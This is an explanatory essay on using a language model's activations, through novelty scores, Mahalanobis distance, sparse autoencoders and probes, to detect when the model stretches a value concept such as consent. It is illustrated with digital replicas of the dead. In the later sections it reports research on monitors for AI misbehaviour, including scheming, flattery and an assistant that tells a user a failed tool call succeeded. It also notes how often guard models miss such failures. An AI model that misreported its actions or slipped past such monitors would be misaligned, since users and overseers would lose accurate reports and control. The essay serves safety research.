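# Internal representations as signals that a language model is stretching a concept

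## What does it mean for a model to stretch a concept, and why look inside it?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns concepts like consent, harm and fairness from examples. These include passages of ordinary text and answers that raters have marked as good or bad. The examples cover a limited range of cases, but the model also uses the concepts outside that range. A model stretches a concept when it applies the concept to a case that those examples do not settle.

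AI safety researchers would like to know when a model is stretching a concept, so that it can ask a person or hold back before acting on a doubtful reading of a value. One idea is to look for signs in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text. Most of the relevant experiments measured something else, such as wrong answers to factual questions or toxic language, and it is unclear how far their results apply to values.

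### Consent and the dead

Consent has a fairly exact meaning in law. *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, Onwurah's briefing on a bill for the UK Parliament, quotes the definition in UK data protection law: a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. An adult patient who signs a form before an operation meets every part of this definition, because the same person hears the proposal, understands it, could refuse it, and agrees.

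In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage incident in Arizona. For the sentencing hearing in 2025, Pelkey's family used family photos and a YouTube video to make a video in which an AI avatar of him addressed the judge. It appears to be the first such video in a US court, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. O'Grady (2026), in *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living*, reports that Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, left out anything she was not sure he would have said, including that he forgave Horcasitas. The judge gave Horcasitas ten and a half years, more than the prosecution had asked for. In September 2026, an appeals court threw out the sentence and called the trial court's reliance on the video a "fundamental error".

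That ruling is about what a judge may rely on at sentencing. Whether anyone had consented to the avatar, or could have, is a separate question on which informed people disagree. In New York, commercial use of a dead person's voice or likeness now requires prior consent from heirs or executors, as Debevoise's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025) explains. Onwurah's bill would ban digital twins made without the person's explicit consent, but would allow an exemption for the dead. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) summarises a proposal by the ethicists Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, who would prefer explicit consent from the person while alive and accept permission from the next of kin as a minimum. They also want consent from the mourner who will talk to the replica.

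Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, doubt that one act of permission is enough. A replica may outlast its original software, pass to other relatives, or reach an unintended audience, and they argue that authority must stay traceable through these changes. They examined the public documents of 93 systems that make such replicas or could be used to make them, and found little information about consent or authority in 82. Seventeen of the systems commemorate pets, which cannot consent.

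We cannot use the ordinary examples to choose among these answers because all of the answers fit them. "Ask the person whom the act concerns", "ask whoever has authority to speak for that person" and "ask whoever holds the records" all lead to the same result for the adult patient with the form. There are precedents for speaking on another's behalf, such as parents consenting to a child's treatment, but the child will live with the result. The dispute is over whether that precedent extends to the dead.

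### Model splintering and value splintering

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this sort of breakdown model splintering, in which features or concepts that hold in one model of the world break down in the move to another. ("Model" here means a picture of how the world works, which a language model may contain.) In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he explains it with the physics of gases. A simple picture of a gas has three features, pressure, volume and temperature, related by the ideal gas law. A richer picture has moving atoms. If the atoms are all of one kind, the ideal gas law can be derived from the richer picture as a statistical summary, so nothing has broken down. If they are of several kinds, the ideal gas law may be slightly off, and something like the van der Waals law, which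 corrects for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, is more accurate. To formalize the idea, Armstrong translates the features of one picture into those of the other and checks whether the two assign the same probabilities.

Physics is an easy case because an old concept usually has one clear successor. Armstrong finds exceptions even there, such as "temperature", whose successors are both a quantity in thermodynamics and the feeling of being hot or cold.

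Moral concepts split less cleanly. Armstrong's lecture slides, *“Generalised” models*, put "Honour is vital" next to "Happiness is important" under the heading of morality past, present and future. A European gentleman of 1800 could use "honour" to mean keeping his word, courage, his family's reputation or his readiness to fight a duel, and he seldom had to say which he meant. Anyone who wants to be honourable today has to choose among these meanings, and most people still include keeping promises but no longer include duelling.

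Armstrong uses the term value splintering for cases where a goal depends on the broken concept. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer he co-wrote, defines it as a value function, reward or goal becoming invalid because the underlying model has splintered. The primer uses death as an example. For most of history a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain occurred together, so a stopped heart was an adequate definition of death, but a police robot using that definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons.

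The stakes are higher when a concept defines a value than when it only describes something. Armstrong's post *Reward splintering for AI design* considers happiness in people with a form of amnesia that prevents them from forming new memories. If an AI tasked with increasing happiness concluded that these people lack "true happiness", their happiness would no longer count and the AI would be free to sacrifice it to other goals, even though the conclusion may look like a minor clarification of the category.

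The same post proposes that the AI should first detect that its reward has splintered, and only then decide how to extend it. Suppose people click "happy" or "disappointed" after talking to an AI, and in the training examples the clicks match their smiles almost perfectly. Then "get clicks" and "get smiles" both explain the reward. The doubt does no harm until the AI meets smiling people who leave without clicking, and bored people who click at random. To measure it, the post gives each candidate reward *r* a weight *f(r)*, which is larger the better *r* fits the examples and the simpler it is. It writes *m(r)* for the most that the AI could expect to achieve if it pursued *r* alone. The measure of splintering is then

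Σ *f(r)* *m(r)* − *m*(Σ *f(r)* *r*),

which is what the AI could get by pursuing every candidate separately, minus what it can get by pursuing their weighted sum with a single plan. Take two candidates, each with weight 1, and a best possible score of 10 on each. If one plan scores 10 on both, the measure is 20 − 20 = 0. If the best compromise scores only 6 on each, it is 20 − 12 = 8. Above some threshold, the AI should turn cautious or ask people for more examples, ideally the ones that best separate the rival readings.

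The formula needs a list of candidate rewards and a way to work out the best plan for each. Nobody has such a list for a language model's concept of consent, so the signals that researchers can compute from a real model are rough substitutes for the formula.

### Is it a new problem?

A reader who replied to one of Armstrong's posts asked how splintering differs from concepts already named in machine learning, and whether it was just these concepts in the context of alignment. One is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors that do equally well in testing but may behave very differently in use. Another is the Rashomon effect, in which many different models explain the same data equally well. There is also a large literature on out-of-distribution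 robustness, which is how well a system copes with inputs different in kind from its training examples.

Splintering is largely a form of out-of-distribution behaviour. Franklin and colleagues describe it that way, and on the podcast AXRP, Armstrong places a repainted car and a revolution in physics on one continuum. But the older terms don't specify which changes matter. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the Bitcoin blockchain is longer on almost any day than it has ever been, so in a sense every concept is always in new territory. Armstrong agreed that splintering never stops, but replied that only the concepts close to human values need extending, and hardly anyone cares about the length of a blockchain for its own sake. Filan's other example of a new feature of the world, turning off everyone's consciousness, does bear on human values.

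Armstrong admits that this reply relies on human judgement to decide what is relevant. A detector that measures distance from past examples lacks that judgement.

The remedy differs too. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) distinguishes a multiplicity of models that shrinks as data accumulate from one that persists however much of the same data is added. Only different data or further assumptions can remove the persistent kind. Consent for the dead looks like an example of it. A million more forms signed by adult patients would not help a model find an answer, because all of those patients are consenting for themselves. So the sceptical reader was right about the mechanism, but a good out-of-distribution detector would not necessarily find the cases where a value is in doubt.

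Friedrich Waismann discussed such cases in his 1945 paper *Verifiability*. He asked what we should say of an animal that looked and behaved like a cat but then grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Our use of "cat" doesn't settle whether to call this animal one. Waismann called this feature of words open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already waver in using it, whereas "gold" may be perfectly exact today and still have open texture, because no definition covers every case that could arise.

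The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law with the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart held that words like "vehicle" have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases, where a judge has to choose. Lon Fuller replied in 1958 with the example of a working military truck that some citizens want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful whether the rule should apply to it, given the rule's purpose.

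### Unfamiliar text and contested values

A case can be hard to classify under a concept even when the text describing it is ordinary. Waismann's giant cat is strange, but Hart's example involves only roller skates, parks and by-laws, which will appear many thousands of times in a language model's training data.

We therefore need to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from contested cases. An input is unfamiliar to the extent that its wording, topic or format is rare in what a model or detector has seen. A case is contested if informed people disagree about whether a value concept applies, and settled if they agree. An input can be unfamiliar, contested, both or neither, as these prompts about consent illustrate.

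| | Settled | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar text** | "An adult reads the leaflet, asks the nurse two questions and signs the form for a flu jab. Did she consent to it?" | "A man clicks 'I agree' on terms he has not read. Did he consent to the sale of his data?" |
| **Unfamiliar text** | "LOG 7731-K, kelp barge 9: deckhand says NO x3 to glyph-ink; artificer straps him down, inks him anyway. Consent Y/N?" | "A son trains a chatbot on his late mother's letters. The chatbot agrees to publish her diaries. Has she consented?" |

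The barge log is unusual in vocabulary, setting and format, but no sensible reader hesitates over it. The question about unread terms is very common in writing on consent, yet people have argued over it for decades. Armstrong gives a similar example on AXRP. He says human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between human and non-human is mostly clear, and that some of the fiercest fights are over embryos and fetuses, where it is not. A great deal has been written about those fights.

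A prompt can also move from one row to the other while the dispute remains unresolved. Journalists and scholars have been writing about digital replicas of the dead, so the topic will be more familiar to a model trained on their articles than it was to earlier models, but the articles do not settle who may consent.

A safeguard needs to find value-relevant ambiguity, which is doubt about whether or how a value concept applies when the answer changes what ought to be done. A detector of unfamiliar text would stop the model at the barge log but miss the unread terms.

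### Some terms from machine learning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. Each list passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and every layer recomputes the numbers, drawing on the tokens that came before. The numbers at a given layer are called its activations. A list of 4,000 numbers, for example, is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, called the representation space. Texts that the model treats alike tend to lie near each other in this space. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

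A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one for consent, a researcher collects several hundred descriptions of acts, labels each as consensual or not, and records the activations at one layer. A fitting procedure then finds a weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the act is consensual. If the probe does well on descriptions it has not seen, the information is present at that layer in a form that is easy to read. Testing whether the model uses that information when it writes an answer requires a different experiment.

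Researchers often grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random target case above a random non-target case, with ties counting half. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. AUROC depends heavily on the choice of cases. For example, a detector that responds only to unfamiliar text gets 0.5 at picking out contested prompts from a set with 100 of each kind in the table. Removing the familiar contested prompts and the unfamiliar settled ones raises its AUROC to 1, because all the remaining contested prompts are unfamiliar and all the remaining settled ones are familiar.

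A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Calibration is well defined for questions about dates and capital cities. Contested cases have no agreed answer key, so to measure calibration a researcher must first decide what counts as right, perhaps the majority view of a panel, and the result depends on that decision.

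Another common distinction is between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information, so more data could reduce it. For example, a model whose training data stopped in 2024 has no information about how long a sentence Horcasitas received in 2025. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for a perfect model, because a question such as "Name a town in Arizona" has several answers. Doubt about Pelkey's consent fits neither label well. Some of it is epistemic, since a letter stating his wishes would help. The rest resembles aleatoric uncertainty because no further fact would remove it. However, Tucson and Phoenix are equally good answers to the question about towns, while it matters a great deal which view of consent a model acts on.

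### Why a confident answer may hide the breakdown

At each step, a language model produces probabilities for the next token, whether or not its concepts fit the case. It has no separate output for signaling that a concept has stopped working. It can write a sentence saying so, but only if its training has made such a sentence likely at that point.

Simpler systems fail in the same way. Franklin and colleagues cite agents that learned CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right. They also cite a medical classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but was actually detecting chest drains, which are used to treat them. In both cases, the training fit two readings of the task, and the system learned one without its behaviour showing that there was another. A chatbot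 that fluently asserts that Pelkey's family "provided consent on his behalf" may likewise have applied one reading of the rule about next of kin without showing that there was another.

We look inside a model because its activations may contain information that its answer leaves out. The activations might encode both that the family agreed and that the man himself never did, while the answer mentions only the family's agreement. The conflict could then be detectable at some middle layer even though the text shows no sign of it.

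This hope depends on the network having been trained on examples that separate the parts of a concept, since otherwise it may have no internal distinction for a detector to find. Armstrong gives an example on AXRP in which images of a zero above a zero are labelled "zero" and images of a one above a one are labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the images contain hundreds, since any curve of either digit would be enough to tell the two labels apart. Which features are useful to distinguish depends on what other images the system has to handle, such as a zero above a one. Today's language models have been trained on text about wills, organ donation, guardianship and image rights, so their training probably separates the parts of consent. That is less safe to assume for a concept whose parts a new technology will separate for the first time.

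Researchers have used three kinds of signal. A novelty score increases with the distance, in representation space, between an input and a reference set of ordinary examples. Probe confidence is the distance between a probe's predicted probability and one half. Sampling consistency is the degree to which repeated answers to the same prompt agree in meaning. Its best-known measure is semantic entropy, and it can be measured without access to the model's activations.

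## Can distance from past activations show that a concept is being stretched?

A novelty score measures distance from a reference set of ordinary examples, so it needs no examples of unusual cases. This is attractive for a safeguard because nobody can list in advance every case that will stretch a concept such as consent. But an input can lie far from the ordinary examples for many other reasons, such as its length, topic or source website.

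### Computing a novelty score

Suppose we want a warning when a model applies "consent" to an unusual case. We first collect a reference set of perhaps a thousand short descriptions of ordinary cases, such as patients signing forms and tenants letting in plumbers.

Next we choose a layer and reduce each text to a single point. A description of 50 tokens produces 50 lists of activations at every layer, and the usual solution is to average them. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which describes a safety filter for software built on language models, averages over the tokens at the second-to-last layer. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses only the last token and records how its activations change from each layer to the next. The choice of layer affects what a detector can find. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution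 Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) found that in image classifiers, corrupted photographs were easiest to detect at early layers, while one set of unfamiliar objects was easiest to detect at the last. Odd wording and a doubtful use of "consent" may likewise be easiest to detect at different layers.

We then fit a mean, μ, which is the average position of the reference points, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. With 4,000 activations, Σ has about eight million distinct entries, far too many to estimate accurately from a thousand examples. Researchers therefore reduce the list to fewer numbers, or add a small constant along the diagonal of Σ so that they can invert it.

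Finally, we score new inputs by their distance from the reference set and choose a threshold above which the model should stop or ask. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule, which is to set the threshold so that 95 per cent of fresh ordinary examples pass. One ordinary input in twenty then raises a false alarm, which is a lot for a chatbot with millions of users.

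### Three kinds of distance

The most common measure is Mahalanobis distance:

*d(x)* = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction according to how much the reference set varies along it. If the activations vary independently, you can compute the distance by dividing each activation's difference from its mean by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

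For example, a model might have only two activations, both averaging 0 over the reference set, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) scores 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, and the point (0, 1.5) scores 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3. The second point is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance but scores as twice as unusual, because the reference examples vary less in that direction.

The rescaling can make a large difference. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones and got an AUROC of 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 with ordinary distance. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* likewise finds that anomalies are clearest in directions where normal processing varies little.

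Relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for text that is odd in general by taking the input's distance from the reference set and subtracting its distance from a broad background collection. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, used a large sample of web pages as the background. Two of the prompts about consent from the previous section can illustrate the effect, with made-up distances. The log from the kelp barge might lie 40 from ordinary descriptions of consent and 38 from web text in general, for a relative score of 2. The question about the late mother's chatbot, in plainer English, might lie 25 from the first and 15 from the second, for a relative score of 10. Plain Mahalanobis distance would rank the barge log as stranger, while relative distance would rank the chatbot question as stranger. *Towards Robust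 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual reason for this correction, which is that the plain version works on inputs that differ greatly from the reference set in meaning and style but often fails on those close to it in meaning. It adds that the relative version rests on statistical assumptions that do not hold for every dataset.

A nearest-neighbour score is the average distance from the input to its *k* closest reference examples, where *k* is often ten. It doesn't use the mean or covariance of the reference set, and it suits a varied set because an ordinary input has to resemble only a few examples and can be far from the centre of them all.

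### The effect of text length

These scores can look better than they are if the unusual texts differ from the ordinary ones in some trivial way. Saghir (2026) examined this problem in *Useful Features, Backward Scores* using four datasets, each divided into ordinary and unusual examples: polite and toxic chatbot conversations, harmless prompts and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), normal and hateful tweets, and normal and spam text messages. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 600 million parameters.

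In the collections Saghir used, the average spam message was 2.3 times as long as the average normal one, and jailbreaks were 3.3 times as long as harmless prompts. A score that only rises with length would therefore separate the two kinds of text well in both cases. To remove this advantage, Saghir sorted the texts into bins by token count and kept equal numbers of ordinary and unusual texts from each bin.

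One score, which Saghir adapted from a method for catching false statements in a model's answers, fell to near chance after length matching. It combines the spread of the activations across a text's tokens with their drift from layer to layer. Its AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530 on spam and from 0.836 to 0.455 on jailbreaks. Only 30 per cent of the spam collection remained after matching in the main analysis, so the matched results apply only to messages of the lengths that both kinds share. Saghir's own Mahalanobis score did not fall on spam, where its AUROC was 0.828 before matching and 0.848 after it.

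Length also complicates tests on a model's answers. Agnimo and colleagues studied answers that Llama-2-13B wrote from supplied documents. People found unsupported statements in 27 per cent of the shortest fifth of answers and 85 per cent of the longest fifth. Using token count alone to identify answers with unsupported statements gave an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any uncertainty measure the researchers tried on that model and task.

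A test on consent could easily have the same flaw. "She read the form and signed it" describes a settled case in seven words, but describing the case of the dead mother's diaries means introducing a son, some letters and a chatbot before the dispute is clear. If the contested cases in a test are longer than the settled ones, a detector could separate them by length without responding to consent.

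### Scores that rank the wrong way round

Saghir's second, more surprising finding is that the Mahalanobis score sometimes ranked the unusual texts as more ordinary than the ordinary ones, even when their lengths were matched.

The score used nine features of how a text's activations change as they pass through the network, such as how sharply they turn between neighbouring layers. For each of the four collections, Saghir estimated the mean and covariance of these features from 200 to 250 ordinary examples. For comparison, Saghir also trained a simple linear classifier on the same features, using labelled examples of both kinds. Saghir later used two further collections, one of comments on news sites and one of ironic tweets, as checks. The results on length-matched examples held back for testing were as follows.

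| Unusual texts | AUROC of distance score | AUROC of labelled classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 0.444 | 0.644 |
| Toxic chatbot conversations | 0.457 | 0.656 |
| Ironic tweets | 0.435 | 0.614 |
| Toxic news comments | 0.467 | 0.555 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.657 | – |
| Spam messages | 0.742 | – |

An AUROC of 0.444 means that the normal tweet scores higher than the hateful one in about 56 per cent of random pairs. A moderator who started with the highest scores would, on average, reach the hateful tweets later than in a randomly ordered list. The classifier's AUROC of 0.644 is also modest, but it shows that the features carried some information about hate speech that the distance score did not capture.

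The reversals are fairly small, and the one for toxic conversations could be due to chance. Those for hateful tweets, ironic tweets and news comments are too large to explain easily by chance. An earlier run on news comments was inconclusive.

Why would a distance score run backwards? The answer lies in how spread out each group is. Consider a single feature, measured from the mean of the reference set. If a group of texts has its centre at *m*, we can write each text's value as *m* + *e*, where *e* is its deviation from the centre of its own group. Its squared distance from the reference mean is then

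(*m* + *e*)² = *m*² + 2*me* + *e*².

When we average over the group, the middle term disappears because the deviations average to zero. The average squared distance is therefore *m*², the squared displacement of the group's centre, plus the group's variance around that centre. With many features, squared Mahalanobis distance splits the same way once each direction has been rescaled.

Now suppose that the ordinary texts have their centre at 0 and a variance of 1. Their average squared distance from 0 is 0 + 1 = 1. The unusual texts have their centre at 0.6 and a variance of 0.25, so their average is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61. The unusual group is off-centre, but its members lie close together, while many ordinary texts lie far out on either side. If both groups follow a bell curve, the AUROC is about 0.45, close to what Saghir found for hateful tweets.

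The measured values follow the same pattern. Compared with normal tweets, the average squared distance for hateful tweets rose by 0.38 because their centre was displaced and fell by 2.08 because their spread was tighter. For spam, where the score worked, displacement added 5.09 and wider spread added 4.34.

Saghir also tested the explanation by changing how spread out the points were. Moving the hateful tweets outwards from their own centre until they were as spread out as the normal ones raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545. The same change raised the AUROC for toxic conversations from 0.457 to 0.572. Spam was more spread out than normal text to begin with, and equalising the spread lowered its AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. So spread does affect the ranking, but adjusting it can't be used for detection, because someone must already know which texts are hateful in order to move them. Reversing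 the score would help with hateful tweets but make spam detection worse, so labelled examples would still be needed to know when to reverse it.

Saghir did not establish why the hateful tweets cluster. They may do so because they involve only a few targets and insults, while normal tweets cover many topics. Contested uses of a value concept might cluster for a similar reason. Questions about consent and digital replicas nearly all involve a dead person, a relative and a chatbot, whereas ordinary questions about consent involve surgery, sex, contracts and school trips.

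### Where distance worked

Saghir re-examined ten earlier evaluations that had used the same features and found no further significant reversals. The novelty score beat chance in five of them, and the other five were inconclusive. These results do not show that novelty scores are usually reversed. When Saghir repeated the analysis of the original four collections on four other models, the pattern of reversals and successes was almost the same.

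Two of the five successes involved jailbreaks or prompt injections (instructions hidden in text to hijack a model), with AUROCs of 0.623 and 0.711. The other three came from collections of news stories, encyclopedia entries and product reviews, where the highest AUROC was 0.792. The score was indistinguishable from chance on offensive tweets and on ToxiGen, a set of toxic statements.

The contrast was even sharper for nearest-neighbour distance, which Saghir applied to averaged activations from the last layer. It scored 0.891 on spam and about 0.9 at telling sports news from world news, but only 0.302 on toxic conversations. These distance scores seem to be good at detecting a change of subject or format, but they do much worse when the two groups share both and differ in whether someone is being insulted.

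All five models Saghir tested were small, with 360 million to 4 billion parameters. Larger models may arrange hateful and normal text differently.

### Familiar answers can still be wrong

Novelty scores have also done poorly at finding false answers. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on four tasks in which models tend to hallucinate (state things without support). The tasks were answering from supplied documents, answering short factual questions, writing long factual answers, and answering questions about things that do not exist. They used three models, for twelve combinations of model and task.

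Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each ranked among the worst five estimators in ten of the twelve. A third version, which uses a covariance estimate less sensitive to outliers, was among the worst five in seven.

Agnimo and colleagues describe these estimators as signals of familiarity rather than of a model's confidence in its answer. They suggest that a hallucinated answer does not have to look unusual, because the model produced it the same way it produces correct answers. For example, a made-up date in a fluent sentence about a real battle may be as typical of the model's output as the true date.

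Agnimo and colleagues used two older models from 2023, Llama-2 and an early version of Mistral-7B, because one of their datasets contains human judgements only for answers by models of that generation. Newer models could give different results. But the explanation does not depend on a model's age, and it also applies to value concepts. For example, a chatbot that says a dead man's family "provided consent on his behalf" may be stretching the concept of consent, but the sentence is entirely typical.

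### Sparse features and attention pooling

Some recent detectors change what they measure to make distance more discriminating. One approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given text. These features often correspond to recognisable topics or patterns, which single activations seldom do.

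Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, fitted detectors of this kind to safe text only. For a typical model, the autoencoder turned 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, with about 100 active at once. Their simpler detector sorts the safe examples into clusters, keeps the features that are most often active, and adds up the differences between a new input and the centre of the nearest cluster. A second version also adjusts the autoencoder to each cluster.

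They tested the detectors on six models with up to 26 billion parameters. With Llama 3 8B, the simpler detector reached an AUROC of 0.937 on unsafe inputs, against 0.913 for Mahalanobis distance. With Gemma 4 26B, the better of the two detectors reached 0.904 against 0.901. The largest gain over Mahalanobis distance was with GPT-oss-20B, where the AUROC was 0.919 against 0.843. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples did better than all of these methods, with an AUROC of at least 0.97 on every model.

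These figures are far better than Saghir's for toxic text, and they come from larger models, so the reversals do not extend to harmful text in general. They do not show how much of the distance is due to the harm and how much to the way people write harmful prompts. Chen and colleagues also found that unsafe inputs concentrate in a few of the safe clusters, which resembles Saghir's tight groups. When they used a small number of unsafe examples, about 1 per cent of the data, to adjust each cluster's score, the detectors performed close to the best possible. For a concept such as consent, a few dozen cases that people have marked as contested might likewise help more than a better formula for distance.

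Sparse features might also help a person see why an input is unusual. Karmacharya and colleagues compared each picture's features with the average for the class an image classifier had assigned it, and had another model label the features in plain words. They tested this only on images, but a version for text could show whether a prompt about consent stood out because of "nautical slang" or "acting for the dead". Only the second would be a reason to ask someone.

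Hofmann and colleagues replace averaging over tokens with attention pooling, which learns several sets of weights that emphasise different tokens. They then measure a distance for each set. They do this because averaging can erase what makes a text unusual. In their toy example, an ordinary text has two tokens, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unusual one has two at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both texts average to (0, 0), so they can't be told apart by any distance between averages.

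They tested it on a model that summarises BBC news stories, using articles from other publishers, Reddit posts and chat dialogues as the unusual inputs. The average AUROC was 0.989, up from 0.884 with Mahalanobis distance. The improvement was greatest for news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, the articles most similar to the BBC's, where AUROC rose from 0.690 to 0.975.

Attention pooling could matter for values because a single word may change a case completely but have little influence on an average over a long prompt. For example, "A son publishes his mother's diaries with her agreement" is a settled case, but adding "late" before "mother" may unsettle it. However, the evidence for attention pooling so far comes from changes of publisher and format, and a detector that learns from ordinary text which tokens to emphasise won't necessarily emphasise the morally important ones.

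### Is harmful text unusual text?

Ganguly and colleagues make a much stronger claim for distance. They argue that safety systems should model what is acceptable and flag any large departure from it. In their view, harmful prompts have to depart from typical language to exploit a model's weaknesses. Their full system compares each text with its neighbours among about 40,000 safe prompts. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of the offensive texts in two well-known collections, it wrongly flagged 2.0 and 3.5 per cent of safe texts, while the best competing method wrongly flagged 75.2 and 61.7 per cent.

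Those results are impressive, but the harmful texts came from collections of offensive posts and the safe ones from collections of chatbot instructions. A detector can distinguish an angry tweet from a recipe request without detecting offensiveness. The system also measures distances between representations from models built to capture sentence meaning, rather than between a chatbot's own activations.

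The separation between two kinds of text shrinks when both come from the same source. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) took 100 hateful and 100 other tweets from a single collection about the 2020 US election and averaged their last-layer activations in GPT-oss-20B. They divided the typical distance between the groups by the typical distance within them, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. The ratio was 1.012 for hateful and other tweets, compared with 1.406 for sentences about computer science and sentences from or about Shakespeare. Ponde and colleagues connect the low ratio to people's disagreement about what counts as hate speech. But the tweets also share a topic, unlike the academic sentences, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of an ambiguous concept from that of a shared topic. The model could still represent the distinction despite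 a low ratio because, as Saghir's classifier illustrates, a difference in a few directions can be lost when we measure distance across all of them.

Distance may still be useful as a supplement to other safeguards. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested guard models, which read conversations and flag unsafe ones, on seven kinds of misbehaviour that they had removed from the training data, including scheming and extreme flattery. On average, a guard alone caught 39 per cent of the failures. Adding Mahalanobis distance and a measure of how badly a model predicts the text raised this to 45 per cent. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a similar finding on a benchmark called MAAD, where Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall across seven kinds of failure.

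An example from Feng and colleagues shows how the supplement works. In the training data, whenever an assistant calls a software tool, the call succeeds and the conversation is safe. In the test, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it succeeded. The guard has learned that tool calls are safe and misses the lie, while the distance detector flags the unfamiliar error message. Here the unfamiliar text and the misbehaviour happen to coincide. The researchers also included harmless conversations translated into Swahili, which are unfamiliar to the detector but settled, like the barge log. But they set their alarm threshold on familiar safe conversations, so false alarms on the Swahili ones do not affect the 45 per cent figure.

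No distance measure has proved reliable in every setting. *NLP-ADBench* compares 19 algorithms for finding unusual text in eight datasets and found that none was best on all of them. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules on models deliberately made to behave oddly. Some combinations worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

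### A reference set of past uses

If the reference set consists of past uses of "consent", a distance score measures how much a new text differs from them in everything the chosen layer encodes. Whether the concept still applies is at most one of those things. The question about the late mother's diaries would probably score high, since few past uses involve a chatbot trained on letters. But this question might also score high: "A son trains a chatbot on his late mother's letters. His sister asks to borrow the letters, and he says yes. Did he consent to lend them?" The setting is just as new, but the answer is plainly yes. If the two questions got similar scores, we would know that the detector was responding to the setting. Comparing pairs like this, matched for length and topic, would be a much better test than comparing contested prompts with arbitrary ordinary text.

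A reference set of past uses drawn from real writing will include many contested ones, such as arguments about unread terms and conditions, and the detector will count these as normal. We could leave them out, but then somebody has to decide which uses are contested, which is what we wanted the detector to do. The detector could still help with new cases that resemble the ones we removed.

Measuring distance from a single mean can also miss borderline cases. Suppose clear cases of consent sit near +1 on some feature and clear cases of refusal near −1, in equal numbers. The mean is 0, so a borderline case halfway between them gets the lowest possible score. Giving each group its own mean, as *AdaptiveGuard* does for safe and unsafe text, would solve this. If each group had a standard deviation of 0.2, the borderline case would lie five standard deviations from either mean. A nearest-neighbour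 score would also be high for the borderline case, and it wouldn't need labels.

Neither remedy helps if a contested case lies well inside one of the groups. The man clicking "I agree" on terms he has not read is probably such a case, because contracts, court rulings and websites have described such clicks as consent for decades. People who think he did not consent believe that many of those past uses were mistaken.

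## Does a probe's confidence fall when its concept is carried too far?

A novelty score responds to everything a layer encodes, while a linear probe uses only the information that helps separate its labelled examples. The probe also gives a probability, and a value near 0.5 could be a simple warning sign. If a probe for consent gives 0.97 for a signed form and 0.52 for a chatbot that speaks for a dead woman, perhaps the model should stop and ask about the chatbot.

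### How a probe arrives at its probability

The usual probe is a logistic regression:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*).

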